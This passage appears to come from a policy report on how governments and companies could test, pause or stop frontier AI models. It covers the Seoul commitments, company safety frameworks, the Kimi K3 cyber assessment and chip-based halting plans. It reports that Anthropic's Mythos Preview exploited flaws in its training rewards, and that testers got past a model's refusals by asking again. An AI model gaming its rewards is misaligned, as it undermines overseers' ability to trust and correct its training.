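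Brokers that let clients trade directly through their systems are a closer parallel to developers that host models. Under the European Commission's trading rules, such a broker must vet each client, give it a unique code, apply its own limits to the client's orders and be able to cut the client off. A developer that sells access to a model could do the same for companies that run powerful agents. This would make it easier to trace a customer's agents after an attack, though vetting every user of a popular chatbot would be impractical.

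No American law requires an AI developer to hold a licence that it could lose. But financial rules also place duties on the firm that uses the software. ESMA says that a firm remains fully responsible for an algorithm it buys, and must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. Governments could apply this principle to any business that uses an AI agent, even if the agent is built on an open-weight model. The rule would cover an agent in a wholesaler's back office, which the model's developer can't control, but it wouldn't deter a criminal who had downloaded the same model.

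Supervisors can download and test open-weight models themselves, but to test hosted ones they need the developer's agreement or, as in the EU, the power to demand access. They could also ask developers for a bank-style repair plan after each serious jailbreak, with a cause, a date and a responsible person, and keep it confidential. The cause would be the hardest part to supply, because a developer may know only that a jailbreak works and that a new classifier seems to block it, whereas a bank can usually trace a break-in to a weak password or a missing patch.

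## The Seoul commitments and international rules

EU financial regulators can accept each other's hacking tests of banks because they share a method. Frontier models have users in far more countries, but no treaty sets out how governments should test a model or when they should stop one. The closest thing to a worldwide rule is a set of promises that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

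### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at first, and others joined later. The original group included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Mistral AI in France, G42 in the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, and Zhipu.ai in China.

The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), covers both testing and stopping. The companies promised to conduct internal and external red-teaming for "severe and novel threats" and to give outsiders incentives to find and report weaknesses. They did not promise testers a minimum number of hours or any particular level of access.

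The companies also promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. "In the extreme", they promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

This last promise, which press reports called a kill switch, mainly concerns unfinished or unreleased models. For a model already in use, the companies promised only to have "explicit processes" for dealing with risks that reached a threshold. Each company could choose those processes. It also chose its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate".

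The commitments carry no penalties, and companies had been slow to keep an earlier promise. At the previous summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had not given the British institute pre-release access by late April 2024. The institute's access improved later.

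### Frameworks for models not yet in use

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all published safety frameworks. Perez examined the current versions and found that they provide for delaying a model's development or release, but do not require the company to be able to halt a model in use. Microsoft's more general Responsible AI Standard discusses interruption in more detail, but it does not require developers to build a way to interrupt a system either.

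| Company and date | What can delay or end a model | What the framework provides for a running model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The lack of a strong safety argument, but only in certain competitive situations | No stopping procedure |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Unacceptable remaining risk before release | No stopping procedure |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A "Critical" level of capability, until the company has specified safeguards for it | Limits on what a misaligned model can reach, but no stopping procedure |
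| Microsoft, 2022 | Evidence that a system is unfit for its purpose, though the developer may fix it instead | Overseers must know how to interrupt it, and developers must describe how to roll it back |

Companies with these gaps can still stop a model. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within five hours of receiving the government's letter. But a company that has not decided in advance who may stop a model, and on what evidence, has to decide while something is going wrong. OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge such evidence before the Hugging Face break-in, and they let the hacking test continue.

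Companies sometimes delay their own work. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that in February it had undone part of the training of Mythos Preview, after finding that the model was exploiting flaws in how training rewarded it. It had also frozen some of its training environments in April. Perez notes that the company disclosed neither decision at the time. Outsiders therefore can't infer from a lack of announced delays that a company never delays, or check whether it delayed when its framework required it to.

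### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic's promise to pause has weakened since the Seoul commitments. Its original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such protections. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026.

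The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), promises a delay in two situations. In one, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparably capable model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every such competitor can show that it has contained catastrophic risks, and Anthropic hasn't yet matched their protections. Neither promise applies if several companies are close in capability and one of them is careless. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in such cases.

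The company argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This is a fair account of the incentives, but every company could make the same argument, and then none would pause.

The Seoul commitments made no exception based on what competitors did, but companies could change their approach if they explained the change publicly, and Anthropic did so. Anthropic can therefore claim to have respected the commitments, even though it no longer makes the unconditional promise that gave them much of their value.

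Thresholds are also hard to apply, as Anthropic found with its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for progress to double, compared with both the expected rate and the fastest extended period before AI contributed much to the work. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause. If a company triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods in a normal year, the combined effect is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. Doubling the rate means making two years of such progress in one, which is equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one.

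In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build.

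*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But the Seoul text specified that it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached a threshold. Even with extensive access to internal data, METR could say only that a breach was plausible. A government with less access would have found it even harder to decide.

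Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause unless one of its two conditions about competitors applies. Its plan instead calls for stronger security, closer monitoring of AI development inside the company, externally reviewed risk reports, and better red-teaming. Anthropic wanted its own team to find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached this goal in October 2026. The company ran and judged the test itself, comparing an automated system with the bounties for its biological-weapons classifiers.

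### What governments have agreed

Governments have agreed on broad principles but left the details to companies. The G7's voluntary 2023 code of conduct recommends internal and independent external testing, including red-teaming. The OECD's AI Principles are also non-binding. Perez notes that they call for mechanisms, "as appropriate", that let people override, repair or safely decommission AI systems.

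The Council of Europe's Framework Convention is a treaty on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in 2024 and binds the countries that ratify it. Those countries must consider whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but Perez found no binding power or duty in the treaty to stop an AI system. It also largely exempts systems still in development, the stage at which some of the most serious accidents of 2026 began.

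At Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The signatories included the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, but not China. Governments also aimed to develop proposals on severe risks before the Paris summit, according to *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the declaration at that summit, as Prabhakar and colleagues note. Those two countries' testing institutes have published the most about frontier models.

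The institutes have cooperated more closely than the governments have. Their international network began work in November 2024, and its members have run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare methods. These exercises could solve part of the comparison problem that Chouldechova and colleagues found. The network can recommend a method, but it can't require a company to submit a model or a government to accept another's result.

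The United Nations has the widest membership but the least power over developers. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to hold its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Neither body can order a test or a shutdown, but both let countries without a testing institute take part in the discussion. The panel's job is to summarise evidence without prescribing policy, and it does not cover military AI.

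### Forty instruments, seven binding rules

Only seven of the 40 instruments in Perez's survey contain binding stop requirements, and all seven are national or regional. They are the five Asian measures, the EU AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act.

The California law requires the provider of an AI system to revoke a company's licence within 96 hours if the company alters the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made. The law has little to do with emergencies, and everyone else can continue to use the system.

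Of the seven, only the EU Act, Korea's 2020 law and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop a system in operation. The other four act on a service or its use, for example by suspending a website. None of the 40 instruments fully explains how several companies should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again.

In July 2026 many countries, including Australia, Canada, India, Singapore and the United Kingdom, had no binding AI statute to build on. The United Kingdom had a leading testing institute, but no AI statute gave anyone the power to act on its findings.

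Perez's survey leaves out rules for older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, so the count doesn't include Europe's rule on kill functionality for trading algorithms. The count also gives a company policy the same weight as a law covering 27 countries. But however the instruments are counted, there is no international power to stop a frontier model.

### Models nobody can recall

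The Seoul promise to withhold dangerous models matters most when a developer plans to publish the weights. Once people have downloaded them, the developer can never again monitor users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. Users can also remove the model's safeguards. Red-teaming therefore has to find the dangerous faults before publication.

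Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which gave governments only days to assess the model before then. The British and American institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

In one test, models had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable closed models completed it in six or seven.

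The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker. The result shows that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks without help once it has initial access, but it doesn't show that the model could break into a well-run bank's network. In 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, whereas the leading models managed it in about 20.

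The comparison probably overstates the advantage an ordinary criminal would get from the American models. The institutes switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. These results alone were a weak case for stopping the release, since several closed models were clearly more capable. But even if Kimi K3 had completed all ten attacks, the institutes could only have published the finding four days before the planned release, because neither could order a Chinese company to wait.

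Moonshot was not among the first companies to sign at Seoul, but Zhipu was. In June 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was better at hacking than any other open-weight model AISI had tested. AISI found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a task, for example, the testers asked again. Publishing GLM-5.2 would have broken Zhipu's Seoul commitment only if the model had crossed a threshold Zhipu had set for itself.

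Low costs add to the risk because an attacker can afford many failed attempts. AISI estimated that one full attempt at the simulated network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

A ban on open-weight models would have drawbacks. Companies can run such models without sending data to the developer, researchers need the weights for some safety work, and customers don't have to worry that a supplier will withdraw the model. The London think tank Chatham House argues in *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) that Britain should not follow if the United States tightens its restrictions on Chinese models. A ban would fall hardest on firms that can't afford the leading American models. The paper cites an investment firm's estimate that about 80% of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones.

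A narrower rule could require independent testing before publication and block only models above an agreed level of danger. Companies could still publish most models. But the rule would work only if every country with a capable developer adopted it, because a single country that allowed dangerous models to be published could supply them to everyone else.

### Disagreements between countries

The US and Chinese governments have the most power over frontier developers, and each has reason to fear that strict rules at home would let the other country get ahead. To trust a common rule, each would need a way to check that the other was following it. Red-teaming is an awkward way to check, because foreign testers who attacked an unreleased model would also learn what it could do.

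Even friendly governments do not formally recognise each other's tests of frontier models. A developer that satisfied the American testers could still have to satisfy the EU's AI Office, which may use different methods and have different access. Some repetition is useful because a second team may find what the first missed. But a small country cannot repeat every test, and China's compulsory tests mainly concern unlawful content, so they would not help a regulator worried about hacking.

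Mutual recognition would require common minimum standards for each test, covering which version of the model to attack, how much time and computing power to allow, and what counts as success. The assessment of Kimi K3 is a modest precedent, because UK AISI and CAISI jointly published one set of results, and each attempt at the simulated network had the same computing limit.

Governments would also have to agree on what justifies stopping an agent. Vietnamese officials could suspend one that emptied bank accounts, but Korea's emergency power covers only physical danger. The countries might also disagree about restarting it. If one accepted the developer's repair and another did not, the developer would have to keep the agent away from users in the second country, which is difficult when agents work across borders.

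A stop in one country can also harm people elsewhere, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 showed. An international rule could require a government that orders a stop to notify other governments, exempt essential users where that is safe, and share its evidence by a fixed date. Countries without frontier developers would benefit most from this rule, but they have little to offer the American government in return.

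### Halting AI through its chips

One group of proposals would avoid many of these disagreements by controlling chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) starts from the fact that training a frontier model takes a large number of advanced chips, which come from a few dozen highly specialised factories. If governments knew where the chips were, they could limit training, restrict inference or shut down a data centre without first agreeing on how to interpret a red-team report.

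The researchers, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, list 35 measures and rate how close the technology for each is to being ready. They find no technological obstacle to 15 of them, including tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and confirming that a chip factory has shut down. Another 12 need significant work. The remaining eight, including chips that can verify their own location or enforce limits on their use, have no working prototypes. Most of the plans the researchers examined rely on some of these eight.

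The simplest plan Barnett and colleagues propose is a worldwide halt to the production of new AI chips. Rival governments could verify the halt with satellite images and electricity records, without seeing each other's models. The researchers think this could delay dangerous AI by decades if governments acted before the world had enough chips to build it. In 2025, they cited a forecast that AI computing power would increase tenfold within two years, and most of that time has now passed.

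Other plans rely on different kinds of pressure. *A Narrow Path* (2024) proposes a treaty to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, with licences for models that use a lot of computing power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that states deter each other from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage the projects. Sabotage would be a kind of kill switch, but without a shared procedure or a way to appeal, and a government that misjudged a rival's project could start a conflict.

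Halting AI development by controlling chips would also give governments much more power over people. These powers would include tracking leading researchers, monitoring their computers and banning some lines of research. If better methods made it possible to build dangerous models with few chips, governments might have to monitor home computers too. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge this expansion of state power but argue that waiting until dangerous AI exists would require far more intrusive measures, which might not work.

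That is a good argument for starting with the least intrusive measures. Registers of large data centres and chip shipments would show governments which facilities they might need to reach in an emergency, even if nobody ever ordered a worldwide halt. Surveillance of researchers is much harder to justify on the same grounds. None of these measures would recall a model like Kimi K3, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

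### Proposals to slow down

The people who build frontier models have mostly asked for a slower pace instead of a halt. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, 1,293 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as Perez reports. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's Shane Legg.

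Two months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for improving models' capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. It cited the Hugging Face attack and the growing use of AI to develop better AI. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his view that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it to make their models safer.

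Under this plan, companies would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The Argentine outlet Infobae observes in *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) that Anthropic committed to only the first step without waiting for others, and that admitting evaluators lets outsiders watch the company but does not slow it down. The limits on progress would need help from the US government, because competitors that agree to slow down together could break antitrust law.

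Amodei compared a speed limit on self-improving AI to the SALT treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles, and thought such a limit just about possible. It would be harder to verify than the missile limits, because satellites could count missile silos but cannot measure how fast a company's models are improving. Anthropic has had trouble judging that rate for its own models.

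The heads of rival companies responded warmly but briefly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace development and promised to admit evaluators, while Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. It also points to commercial pressure on the companies, since Anthropic was preparing to go public and xAI had raised $20 billion to expand.

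Anthropic was speeding up its own AI development when Amodei published the essay. METR was studying that acceleration at the time, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The acceleration is a reason not to count calls for a slowdown as a safety measure until something obliges the companies to act on them. It does not prove that Amodei's call was insincere, because a company that thinks restraint is useless unless others join would behave the same way.

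In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed putting the idea into law. Its outline covers risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace in general. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed powerful AI could be built safely.

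An American law could bind Anthropic's domestic rivals, which would weaken the company's main reason for not pausing alone, but it would not bind Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help trace an attack but would not limit either country's progress. Prabhakar and colleagues cite a gap of about three to eight months between American and Chinese developers. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, American companies could slow down by only that much before losing their lead. To gain the year or two that Amodei hopes for, they would need an agreement with China or export controls strict enough to slow Chinese developers as well.
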